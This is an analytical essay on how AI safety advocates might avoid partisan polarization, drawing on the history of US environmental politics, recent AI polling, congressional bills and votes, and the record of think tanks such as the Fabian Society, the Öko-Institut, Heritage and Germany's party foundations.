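In 1997 the Senate voted unanimously against any treaty that limited rich countries' emissions but not poorer countries'. The Kyoto Protocol did that, and Clinton signed it but never sent it to the Senate. Researchers polled the public before and after his administration's campaign for the treaty. Overall opinion hardly moved, but strong Democrats became more supportive and strong Republicans less so. This is some of Heninger's best evidence, because it shows voters dividing along party lines within months, while their leaders argued.

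AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* mainly recommends making allies in both parties, including legislators' staff and think-tank analysts, and continuing to try after one party becomes less receptive. Heninger warns against proposing badly drafted laws, since a defeat gives opponents something to rally against. He also advises campaigners to stay out of unrelated disputes, because more people agree with a group about the environment alone than about the environment, abortion and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict together. Local causes help, he argues, because local politics is less partisan and produces unusual alliances.

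Heninger admits that one movement's history is a narrow basis for advice, and he puts more blame on the fossil-fuel companies than on the environmentalists. He compares AI safety to climate change in the 1980s, when most of the public had not yet formed an opinion.

His warning about unrelated disputes is a problem for anyone who wants to found a party, because a party's legislators have to vote on issues like abortion that a pressure group can decline to discuss. Oliver Kuperman's proposed American party would spend most of its time on subjects other than AI, and each position it took would give some voters a reason to distrust its view of superintelligence.

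### The case against Heninger's explanation

A critic who reviewed the report as if for an academic conference recommended rejecting it. The reviewer accepted that the parties had divided and found it plausible that Clinton and Gore were partly responsible. But the reviewer pointed out that both were politicians, and that the report contains little about what environmental organisations did in those years. It gives hardly any evidence that these organisations ignored Republicans, and does not explain what they should have done instead or what would have followed. The reviewer also asked why Gore's fights with the Reagan administration had not divided the parties at the time.

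Other episodes strengthen these objections. The Sierra Club, one of the largest environmental groups, endorsed the Democrat Walter Mondale for president in 1984, and Republican concern about the environment kept rising for the rest of the decade. The Environmental Defense Fund helped George H. W. Bush's Republican White House design the trading scheme for acid-rain pollution that became law in 1990. In 2003 Senator John McCain, a Republican, co-sponsored a bill to cap greenhouse gases. The Republican Party thus moved away from environmentalism even though environmentalists had partners within it.

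The reviewer suggested that a clash of interests made conflict unavoidable. Cutting emissions would eventually destroy the main business of coal and oil companies, which were rich enough to secure a party's protection. On this account, the fight began in the 1990s because governments first proposed climate policies then that would cost the companies serious money, and more outreach to Republican staff would not have reduced those potential losses.

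The reviewer also questioned whether climate policy would have been strong if the issue had stayed bipartisan. Without Gore, perhaps neither party would have attempted much. Gore only narrowly lost the presidency, and if he had won, Heninger might have written about why the alliance with the Democrats succeeded.

### What one party can pass alone

The Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law, is a well-documented case of reform by one party. In 2009 senators from both parties negotiated for months without agreeing on a bill. Democrats then passed their own without a Republican vote, by 60 to 39 in the Senate and 219 to 212 in the House. If they had waited for Republican support, they might have passed nothing. The share of Americans without health insurance fell from about 16% in 2010 to about 8% in 2023. Republicans voted dozens of times to repeal all or part of the law, and their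 most serious attempt failed in the Senate in 2017 by 49 to 51.

Democrats lost 63 House seats in 2010, partly because of Obama's health care law. In 2025, a Republican law made deep cuts to Medicaid, the public insurance programme that Obama's law had expanded.

Democrats' main climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, fared worse. Democrats passed it in 2022 without a Republican vote, and in 2025 Republicans ended or shortened many of its clean-energy tax credits. Both laws gave people something to defend, but people who lose health insurance notice at once, while many of the beneficiaries of clean energy had not yet seen a benefit. A ban on superintelligence would be even harder to defend by pointing to benefits people would lose.

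Senate procedure also limits the comparison. The climate law needed only a simple majority because it dealt with taxes and spending, which special budget rules cover. A ban on a type of AI would almost certainly not qualify for those rules, so it would need 60 votes. Repealing the ban would also take 60 votes, but a president could still decline to enforce it.

### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

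In 2021 the Pew Research Center asked people in 17 rich economies whether they would change how they lived and worked to limit climate change. There was no significant gap between left and right in seven of them, and the American gap was almost twice as large as any other. France and South Korea have bitter party politics but little division over climate. Environmentalism therefore need not belong to the left, and general hostility between parties does not explain the American split.

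This does not settle the dispute between Heninger and the reviewer, because most of the seven countries produce little oil or coal. Canada, a major producer, had a gap of 26 points. Norway, which was not in the survey, is a better test. It depends on oil and gas far more than the United States does, yet all but one of the parties in its parliament signed a common climate agreement in 2008 and 2012. A powerful fossil-fuel industry evidently makes party conflict more likely, but not certain.

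A comparison between issues supports the reviewer's view. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for the substances that damaged the ozone layer, and DuPont, the largest American producer, came to support international limits. The Senate ratified the Montreal Protocol unanimously in 1988. In 2022, long after the parties had split over climate, it approved an amendment to the treaty to phase down a group of powerful greenhouse gases, by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour. American manufacturers supported the amendment because they already made replacements. Even when party conflict was intense, a climate measure could win Republican votes if the affected industry wanted it, although the vote was far from unanimous.

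A study of individual members of Congress could help show whether business interests or environmental groups' neglect of Republicans caused the split. If business interests caused it, Republicans from districts without coal or oil should have supported environmental laws for longer than their colleagues. If neglect caused it, the Republicans whom environmental groups had courted should have kept supporting those laws, even if they came from coal or oil districts.

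The ozone treaty suggests that, for AI, whether companies can tolerate a rule may matter more than how tactfully campaigners present it. AI companies could tolerate audits and incident reports but not a ban on superintelligence, so they would have reason to seek one party's protection from a ban even if the ban's advocates carefully courted both parties.

### The 99–1 vote and what followed

The most quoted sign of agreement between the parties on AI is a Senate vote on 1 July 2025. The House had passed Trump's budget bill by a single vote, and the bill included a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the ban so that states regulating AI would lose some federal money for broadband. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a weaker version with him, then abandoned it and proposed removing the ban altogether, which the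 Senate approved by 99 votes to 1.

The vote total overstates the agreement. Even Cruz voted to remove the ban once it was clear he had lost. NOTUS observes that so many people had condemned the proposal that Republican senators seemed to have almost no choice. Some of them objected to overriding the states, which does not mean they wanted strict rules for AI. Republicans tried to revive the ban in that year's defence bill, and when this failed, Trump signed an order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

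### Voters and legislators

Republican and Democratic voters still want similar things from AI policy. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a mid-September poll of 1,007 likely voters, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans prioritized safety over innovation. The seven-point gap is smaller than the one over environmental spending in the 1970s, and some of it could be chance with a sample of this size.

The same poll shows that many Republicans have taken little guidance from Trump on AI. Among Republicans, 77% approved of his performance as president but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, while 42% were unsure. Among Democrats, 86% disapproved. If Trump made support for AI companies a test of loyalty, the undecided Republicans would be the most likely to change their views, as strong Republicans did over Kyoto.

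Opinion is more divided by party on data centres. In an August survey described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed having one built in their community, already a gap of 24 points.

Polls differed on which party voters trusted on AI. A week after the Times/Siena survey found a slight Republican lead, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic lead. In October, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found a small Democratic advantage, with many people unsure or trusting neither party. This variation suggests that neither party had yet become the one voters clearly trusted more on AI.

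The election may have begun to change that. Voters who called AI a major factor in their choice favoured Democrats by 65% to 33%. An exit poll described in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres in battleground areas. Climate Power, the advocacy group that publicised the poll, campaigned on the issue and had an interest in the result.

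Democrats did well among most groups of voters that year, and people who already meant to vote Democratic may have been more likely to name an issue that Democratic candidates talked about. In the August survey, opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%, and the link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This addresses part of the problem, but the link may still not be causal, since anger about electricity bills could lead someone both to oppose data centres and to vote against the party in power.

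Members of Congress have divided over AI much more than voters have. Before the midterms, a NOTUS journalist, Anusha Mathur, collected public statements and bills from 256 senators and representatives and sorted the members by their attitude to AI. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15% of each party took the other side's usual view. As recently as 2024, all 24 members of a House task force, twelve from each party, had endorsed its 85 recommendations.

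Mathur calls her method subjective. It leaves out more than half of Congress, and members who have spoken about AI may hold stronger views than those who have not. She emailed every member to check her labels. She moved about a dozen Democrats from "critical" to "mixed" after their staff objected, while the only Republican office that asked for a change wanted a more positive label. Democrats were evidently less comfortable being the anti-AI party than Republicans were being the pro-AI party. The labels are also a poor guide to members' views on superintelligence, because one member could count as critical for worrying about privacy and another as positive for wanting faster permits for power lines.

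The bills before Congress give a more precise picture. The table draws on *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of proposals by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

| Bill | Leading sponsors | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), with 11 co-sponsors from both parties | Requires audits and incident reports, and allows emergency orders to suspend a model |
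| AI Agent Accountability Act | Josh Hawley (Republican), Chris Murphy (Democrat) | Creates a right to sue over hacking by AI agents |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat) | Requires companies to be able to shut their systems down |
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Ro Khanna (Democrat) | Prohibits AI capable of improving itself until safeguards exist |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Bans superintelligence and pauses advanced development |

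Republicans are among the sponsors of the bills that companies could obey while still building better models, and Democrats or their allies lead the bills that would stop development, roughly as the reviewer's theory of conflicting interests predicts. But the FRONTIER Act also has a provision, written by a Republican, that deals directly with loss of control. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

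### Votes since the midterms

Congress has held no recorded vote on superintelligence since November, but it has voted on data centres. In September, Senate Democrats blocked a Republican-led bill to protect households from data centres' energy costs because they thought it too weak, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a broader bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would change the rules for federal permits and direct regulators to protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. The bill passed by 62 votes to 33, according to Bommarito Consulting's *BAAJA Passes the Senate, 62–33* (2026), and went to the House. Neither party had 62 senators, so members of both voted for it.

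Some Republicans also changed position under pressure. Hawley became the highest-ranking Republican to support a nationwide moratorium on data centres, according to The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for senator in Texas, and Governor Greg Abbott abruptly reversed their positions before the election, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, but both lost.

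Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). The magazine argues that Republicans had turned against data centres too, which left Democrats with little to attack. Democrats in harder races may also have been more likely to advertise on the issue. If the magazine is right, party competition moved both parties in the same direction, unlike on climate.

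Data centres are an unusually favourable case, though. Republican voters had their own local reasons to dislike them, and a politician can oppose a building without opposing the industry. Few voters have such reasons to demand limits on training AI models, so a Republican who resists those limits risks less.

### How a separate party would affect the division

An issue can divide the existing parties without a new party forming around it. The American split over climate is the widest in Pew's survey, although the American Greens have never won a seat in Congress. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and New Zealand all had Greens in parliament and much smaller gaps. Proportional representation probably helps keep those gaps small, because conservative parties in such systems often need coalition partners and may have to govern with Greens. A party like Sweden's RegleraAI.nu therefore seems unlikely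 to turn half the country against AI safety.

In the United States, a party would more probably speed up the division. It could start from the centre, since voters in both parties want safety, but its first important decision would be whom to support in close races. If it judged candidates by their willingness to restrict superintelligence, most of its endorsements would currently go to Democrats, and Republicans would treat it as a Democratic ally. To avoid this, it could divide its endorsements evenly, but it would then have to support some candidates who opposed its main demand.

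The party's effect on the partisan division over AI safety would depend on its share of the vote. Republican leaders would have little reason to attack a party with 0.5%, and Trump, the Democratic leadership and AI companies' donations would influence the division far more than such a party would. A party with 5% would attract more Republicans to its programme at first, but it would also give Republican leaders a reason to tell their voters that AI safety was a rival party's cause.

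New York allows a less divisive kind of party, because a small party there can nominate a larger party's candidate and the candidate's votes on both lines count together. An AI party could nominate a Republican in one district and a Democrat in another, and each candidate would see how many votes came from the AI party's line. The party would not spoil elections or need its own candidates. However, most states forbid the practice, and the party would still have to find Republicans willing to accept its nomination. Obernolte's bill suggests that some might accept it from a party that asked for audits and emergency powers, but far fewer would accept it from one that insisted on a ban.

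## Whether think tanks change policy, and whose views they carry

Think tanks have no measure of their influence comparable to the votes a small party receives on its own ballot line when it nominates another party's candidate. If Congress passes a law that resembles an institute's report, the report may have persuaded legislators, or it may have described what they already meant to do. The institute may even have seen what Congress was likely to do and written the report to match.

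*Think Tanks by the Numbers*, a guest article by the political scientist Abelson for a transparency group, contrasts two answers that think tank directors give when asked about their influence. One Canadian director told Abelson in an interview that measuring it was "virtually impossible". American directors often claim enormous influence when donors are listening, and point to their numbers.

### What researchers count

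Those numbers record things that leave a trace, and each has a less flattering explanation.

| What researchers count | What else could explain a high count |
|---|---|
| Testimony to committees | The committee's leaders wanted a witness who agreed with them |
| Citations in speeches, reports and the press | A politician wanted support for a decision already made |
| Staff who move into government | The institute attracted people who would have got such jobs anyway |
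| Wording copied into bills | Legislators already wanted the policy and saved themselves the drafting |

*How think tanks drive polarization and policy* (Grossmann, 2024) is an interview with the political scientist E. J. Fagan. He compared how often four think tanks close to the American parties testified before Congress with how far apart the parties were between 1973 and 2017. The two measures rose almost together, with testimony slightly ahead. Fagan takes this as a sign that think tanks were an essential part of the process, but says the fit is too close to take at face value, because it would leave nothing for other causes to explain. Ideological donors and interest groups were also mobilising in those decades, and any two things that rise steadily for forty years will appear connected.

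Judging a think tank's influence by how many of its people join a government can mean getting cause and effect backwards. Scholars Strategy Network (2012) lists Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld among the officials who came to George W. Bush's government from the Project for the New American Century, a think tank that had published an early blueprint for the Iraq War. But both men had run the Pentagon before that think tank existed. Ronald Reagan's first administration is a better example of a think tank's influence. The conservative Heritage Foundation wrote a plan for every federal agency before he took office, and Reagan gave the plan to his department heads and hired many of the people who wrote it.

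Copied text is stronger evidence of influence. *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* describes a project that compared nearly 1,000 leaked model bills from a business lobbying group with all state legislation from 1995 to 2013. A match shows that somebody used the group's draft, but not that the legislature would otherwise have done nothing. Related work by political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found that state legislators with less time, staff and experience relied more on such drafts. This supports the claim that overstretched legislators need outside help with AI, but also suggests they may accept it from whoever offers it first.

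### When think tanks matter

Andrew Rich's *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise* (2004) drew on 135 interviews, a survey of congressional staff and journalists, and case studies of debates on health care, telecommunications and tax. The number of American think tanks had grown from fewer than 70 in 1970 to more than 300, but their influence had not grown in proportion. Politicians listen to a pensioners' lobby mainly because millions of older people vote. A think tank has no voters behind it, so Rich argues that it depends on whether people believe its research. Many of the newer institutes had obvious ideological commitments and sought publicity, which made officials trust experts less in general.

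Abelson similarly found that think tanks have less effect on policy than their media presence suggests, according to Western News, his university's news service. His book *Do Think Tanks Matter?* adds that different think tanks concentrate on different stages of policymaking. One that changes how people see a problem may rarely testify on the bill that follows, so a count of testimony would miss its influence.

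The American welfare law of 1996 shows how long this early influence can take. Charles Murray published *Losing Ground* in 1984 while he worked with the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. He argued that cash aid for single mothers encouraged dependence and births outside marriage. Rich's chapter *The Policy Roles of Experts* traces parts of the law to Murray's critique and to work that built on it. Still, welfare was already unpopular, and Bill Clinton, who signed the law, had promised during his campaign to change the system. Murray's book probably influenced what replaced the old system more than it influenced politicians' desire to replace it.

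Research can also arrive too late to affect a vote. In 1971 a Republican Senate aide, Paul Weyrich, received a useful analysis of a supersonic aircraft programme days after the Senate had voted on it. Rich recounts that the American Enterprise Institute had deliberately held it back because Congress had recently investigated the part the institute's president played in an election campaign. Two years later, Weyrich and a friend founded Heritage to get research to Congress before votes. Of the four think tanks Fagan studied, only Heritage changes its subjects from year to year to follow what Congress is debating.

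Fagan thinks institutes mostly wait for an opportunity. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, Senator Carl Levin and his staff had been working on rules against shell banks, which criminals used to launder money. Terrorists made little use of these banks, but the rules went into the anti-terrorism law that Congress passed weeks after the attacks. The sponsors of the chip-tracking bills similarly had a text ready when the Nvidia scandal broke.

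Fagan's fullest case is Barack Obama's health law. In the late 1980s Heritage proposed requiring everyone to buy health insurance, with subsidies for those who could not afford it, as an alternative to a government-run system. Republicans in Congress took up the idea in the 1990s, Mitt Romney used it in Massachusetts, and Democrats adopted it through the Center for American Progress, a think tank on their side. Heritage opposed the resulting law, which shows that a think tank cannot choose who uses its ideas.

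When Democrats lost their 60th Senate seat in early 2010, many thought the bill was dead. Analysts at another left-leaning institute, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, sent the White House a memo with a 13-step plan for finishing it under budget rules that need only a simple majority. Fagan believes this memo convinced Obama. However, Democrats had already provided for using those rules for health care in their budget the year before, so someone else would probably have suggested it. The memo may have mattered mainly because it showed that a complicated manoeuvre could work, when some of Obama's advisers wanted to settle for a much smaller bill.

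The clearest success in Rich's account is the creation of the Congressional Budget Office in the 1970s. The Brookings Institution, an old and largely nonpartisan think tank, helped design the office, and the Brookings economist Alice Rivlin became its first director. The office has since given both parties cost estimates that neither controls. An AI institute might have a more lasting effect by designing a similar public institution than by winning any single rule.

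But think tanks can also weaken public expertise. In the late 1980s Heritage published a book arguing that Congress had grown too powerful and should cut its own expert staff. Newt Gingrich, a Republican, wrote the foreword. After he became Speaker in 1995, Republicans cut several of those offices and closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on new technologies. Congress therefore lacks the office that would most naturally have studied AI. Fagan suspects that the Republicans expected neutral experts to give unwelcome answers. After the cuts, think-tank testimony rose sharply.

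### Who cites whom

Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), in *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, tested these arguments on about two million documents that American think tanks and government bodies published between 1998 and 2021. When federal, state and city governments cited outside documents, those that referred to at least one scientific publication came most often from think tanks, while those that referred to no scientific research usually came from another part of government.

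That is encouraging for people who want to reach governments through research. However, one scientific reference is a low threshold, and a citation shows only that an official found a document useful. Citations also follow party lines. Committees in the House of Representatives cited left-leaning think tanks more under Democratic control and right-leaning ones more under Republican control. The Senate showed a similar but weaker pattern.

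The think tanks are divided as well. Kim and colleagues examined 51,704 citations between think tanks and found that left-leaning institutes cited one another about ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, while right-leaning institutes cited one another a little more than twice as often as they cited left-leaning ones. The division grew over the period, mainly because left-leaning institutes increasingly favoured their own side in their citations.

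Documents that drew on science were less divided, especially when they used research that other scientists cited heavily. Kim and colleagues found that both sides turned more to institutes without an ideological label, such as RAND, rather than to each other's work. Less partisan subjects may attract more science, and the researchers do not claim that citing science reduces division. The pattern still suggests that an AI institute should try to avoid an ideological label if it wants a hearing whichever party wins, and it gives the field a reason to worry about taking most of its money from one Democratic donor.

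### The Fabian Society

British socialists tried to influence governments through research long before anyone used the term "think tank". A small group of middle-class intellectuals founded the Fabian Society in London in 1884. The reference entry *Fabians* says they wanted, on the whole, influence rather than power. They called their method permeation, which meant joining existing organisations and arguing for socialist measures from within.

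The leading Fabians disagreed about the purpose of permeation. Sidney Webb, a civil servant, thought that fewer than 2,000 people in London effectively decided what happened in England, and he wanted to supply them with workable plans, whatever their party. The French think-tank director has much the same theory about AI and would brief the 100 to 1,000 people who matter most. The playwright George Bernard Shaw, who gave 66 public lectures in one year, wanted to win over radical workers in Liberal clubs and eventually lead them out into a new party.

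By 1893 the Liberal government had disappointed both men. They published a manifesto in which they told the trade unions to raise £30,000 and run 50 candidates of their own. The unions took more than six years to start anything of the kind. At the conference that founded the Labour Representation Committee in 1900, the Fabians had one delegate, their secretary Edward Pease. They received one of the twelve seats on the committee's executive, and the unions received seven.

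The Fabians later claimed a much larger role. Past Tense's *Today in London's radical history* (2018) summarises three claims that the Marxist historian Eric Hobsbawm rejected as largely myth: that the Society had destroyed the influence of revolutionary Marxism in Britain, inspired the Labour Party, and laid the foundations of the welfare state, or at least of local reform in London. Hobsbawm thought the Fabians were simply good at publicity, and in 1892 a tenth of their male members were journalists.

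Much of the record supports him. The unions and the Independent Labour Party, a socialist group with working-class branches, largely created Labour while Webb was still trying to persuade Liberals. The Liberals' 1911 national insurance scheme made workers pay contributions, which Webb and his wife Beatrice opposed.

Hobsbawm's case is weaker on London. Webb won a seat on the new London County Council in 1892 and ran its committee on technical education, where he greatly expanded scholarships and evening classes. He also drafted much of Labour's constitution and programme in 1918, when the party was about to compete for government and needed a detailed plan. After the 1945 election, a majority of Labour's 394 MPs belonged to the Fabian Society. That figure has the same flaw as modern counts of placed staff, since an ambitious Labour politician had good reasons to join whether or not Fabian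 pamphlets had changed their mind.

The Fabians were most useful to organisations that already had power, or were close to it, but lacked a plan, and they did little to create that power. Their most lasting achievement was founding the London School of Economics with money from a donor. Henry Hutchinson, a solicitor, left the Society about £10,000 in 1894, and Webb spent much of it on the school. Ramsay MacDonald, then a Fabian, was among those who thought the money should pay for socialist propaganda. The school has since trained officials and politicians of every party, which is closer to Webb's idea of permeation than to anything Hutchinson clearly asked for.

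### The Öko-Institut

In Germany the protest movement came before the institute. In February 1975 thousands of people occupied the site of a planned nuclear reactor at Wyhl, a wine-growing village near the French border. Opponents also fought the reactor in court, where they needed engineers who could challenge the power company's safety case, but most of Germany's nuclear specialists worked for the industry or the state.

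In November 1977 lawyers, scientists and activists from the anti-nuclear movement founded the Öko-Institut, or Institute for Applied Ecology, in Freiburg. Members' subscriptions and donations paid for its early work, so its staff could criticise reactors without losing industrial clients. They assessed reactor designs for citizens' groups and gave expert evidence. Judges who could dismiss a farmer's fear of radiation had to address technical evidence such as a calculation of how a pressure vessel might burst.

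The institute also gave the movement an alternative energy plan to propose. In 1980 three of its researchers published *Energiewende*, or "energy turnaround", whose subtitle promised growth and prosperity without oil and uranium. They modelled a West Germany that used energy far more efficiently and, by 2030, met roughly half its needs from renewable sources and half from its own coal. The book let opponents of nuclear power answer the charge that they would leave the country short of electricity. That same year a parliamentary inquiry, whose members included one of the institute's founders, Günter Altner, set out four possible energy futures, two of them without nuclear power. "Energiewende" later became the ordinary German name for the country's energy policy.

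Members of the Öko-Institut entered government only when a party appointed them. The Green politician Jürgen Trittin became environment minister in 1998 and replaced the members of the Reactor Safety Commission, which advises the ministry. Lothar Hahn of the Öko-Institut became chairman of the commission. Hahn later led Germany's main reactor-safety research organisation, and his colleague Michael Sailer took over as chairman.

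By then the institute was 21 years old. A government without the Greens would have been much less likely to give these posts to well-known critics of nuclear power, and Trittin would have found few critics with the technical knowledge to do the work if the institute had not existed. This case is the best evidence in either the labour or the environmental record that a party and an institute can make each other more effective.

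AI institutes would find part of this hard to copy. German licensing rules required a company to publish a safety report on a planned reactor before construction, and objectors could study it and demand a hearing. Outside researchers who want to examine an unreleased AI model still depend largely on the company building it. The Öko-Institut itself now earns most of its income from contracts, many of them with government ministries, so it is less independent than it was when its first members funded it.

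### Think tanks against climate policy

The Öko-Institut gave opponents of nuclear power their own experts when most official experts favoured the other side. Conservative American think tanks later did the same for opponents of environmental rules.

*The Organisation of Denial* (2008), by Peter Jacques, Riley Dunlap and Mark Freeman, examined 141 English-language books, published between 1972 and 2005, that disputed the seriousness of environmental problems. More than 92% of the books were linked to a conservative think tank, either because one had published the book or because an author or editor was affiliated with one. The study also examined conservative think tanks that worked on the environment and found that 90% of them promoted sceptical views.

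The books reached readers without the peer review that journal articles must pass. But the link between the books and the institutes does not show that the institutes caused the books to be written, because some authors were probably sceptics before any institute approached them. A count of books also cannot support the researchers' broader conclusion that this work weakened America's commitment to environmental protection. In a later study of 108 books that denied climate change, Dunlap and Jacques again found a strong link, though it was weaker for the growing number of self-published books.

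Other evidence suggests that politicians used the sceptics. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, committees heard from roughly as many climate sceptics as mainstream climate scientists, although sceptics were a small minority in the field. Someone who simply counted testimony would conclude that the sceptics' institutes had gained influence, but the count also reflects what the new committee chairmen wanted to hear.

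Many of the institutes' reports argued that climate policy would cost too much, without disputing the science. Fagan found that Heritage, in estimating the economic effects of one group of climate bills, had assumed wind and solar power would cost the same in 2020 as in 2010. The cost of solar electricity fell by more than 80% over that decade. A legislator without specialist staff would have had trouble spotting the assumption, and the bills had failed long before events disproved it.

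Fagan doubts that the fossil-fuel industry's interests alone explain Republican opposition, since other oil producers, such as Kazakhstan, accept climate science. He attributes much of the opposition to conservative think tanks, but concedes that conservatives may have been easy to persuade because they already disliked large government programmes. The evidence does not settle how much the think tanks added, but they at least gave politicians who wanted to oppose climate laws a respectable reason to do so.

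Any funder can use the same methods. An AI company could pay economists to estimate what a pause would cost, and an institute worried about extinction could choose assumptions that make disaster look more likely. The side that defends existing practice has the easier task, because it wins if legislators remain unsure. People who want to restrain AI companies have to convince legislators that the danger is serious and that a particular law would reduce it.

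### What donors buy

Conservative institutes did not succeed by having more money. In *War of Ideas*, published in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Rich calculates that twelve leading conservative foundations gave policy institutes about $29.5 million in 2002. The 15 largest American foundations, none of them part of the conservative movement, gave $136 million.

Conservative and progressive foundations differed in how they funded policy institutes. In 2000 the conservative Bradley Foundation spent less on them than the more progressive Mott Foundation, but it gave about $3.8 million for general running costs, compared with Mott's $460,000. General support lets an institute move staff to whatever Congress takes up next, whereas a project grant commits it to finishing the project. Heritage also spent about 20% of its budget, or $6.6 million, on public and government affairs, while Brookings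 spent 3%, or roughly $1.2 million, on communications. The categories don't match exactly, but that can't explain such a wide gap.

This seems to conflict with Rich's argument that self-promotion damages think tanks' credibility. Both can be true if promotion mainly reaches people who already agree. Heritage could give Republicans arguments and draft policies without persuading any Democrats, and citation patterns in congressional committees largely fit this explanation. AI institutes that want a ban on superintelligence would need votes from both parties, so Heritage is a risky model for them.

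Donors can also shape research without giving orders. On Think Tanks' *Book Review* (2014) discusses a book by the sociologist Thomas Medvetz, who argues that the need for money, political recognition and media attention limits what think tanks can propose against the interests of donors, politicians or the media. A researcher who expects a grant to end after an unwelcome finding may never start the project. This is hard to detect from outside because there is no report to examine.

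### Whether institutes come before parties

The Fabians organised 16 years before the Labour Representation Committee, and the Öko-Institut was founded just over two years before the German Greens became a party. Neither organisation created the party that followed. Labour needed the unions' members and money, and the Greens grew out of the protest movement that had also produced the Öko-Institut. AI risk already has dozens of institutes but nothing like the unions or the protesters at Wyhl, and more research will not create that kind of support.

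An institute can take the place of a party when the people in power are already willing to act. Webb expanded technical education in London without a Labour majority, but the Öko-Institut's engineers had to wait for a Green minister to act on nuclear power.

American think tanks mostly attached themselves to parties that already existed, and Fagan argues that this helped polarize those parties. In many democracies, he says, a party controls its own think tank and uses it to serve the party's interests, but American parties depend on institutes that belong to wealthy and often ideological donors, who want to change the party rather than just serve it. An American AI party would probably have a similar problem, because it would take its policies from institutes that share a few large funders and might need the same people's money for its campaigns. Its critics could fairly ask whether those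 donors had founded the party to promote their own think tanks' proposals.

### Germany's party foundations

Germany pays for party think tanks out of taxes, so a rich donor who dislikes a report cannot close the think tank that published it. Each established party has a foundation close to it, such as the Konrad Adenauer Foundation for the Christian Democrats and the Heinrich Böll Foundation for the Greens. The foundations do research, run political education courses, award scholarships and keep offices abroad. Together they receive roughly €700 million a year from the federal budget, much of it for their work in other countries.

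The foundations must be somewhat independent of their parties. In the 1980s the Greens asked the Constitutional Court to stop the funding, which they saw as a hidden subsidy to their rivals. The court ruled against them in 1986, holding that the state could fund the foundations if they were independent enough and if it took account of all lasting political movements when distributing the money. The Greens then accepted public money for foundations of their own.

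This replaces dependence on donors with dependence on parties. A foundation is unlikely to attack its affiliated party's main policy, and a party's share of the money depends largely on its results over several elections. The system therefore helps only ideas that already have a party. The quickest way for people concerned about AI risk to benefit would be to persuade the existing foundations to hire staff who understand it, and all of them could do so without making it one party's cause.

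A new party would have to wait much longer. Under a law the Bundestag passed in 2023, with the far-right AfD in mind, a foundation normally qualifies only after its party has entered parliament three times in a row with enough members to form a parliamentary group. Elections are held every four years, so this takes eight years from when the party first wins seats. An AI party with 3% of the vote would not have met the condition even once.
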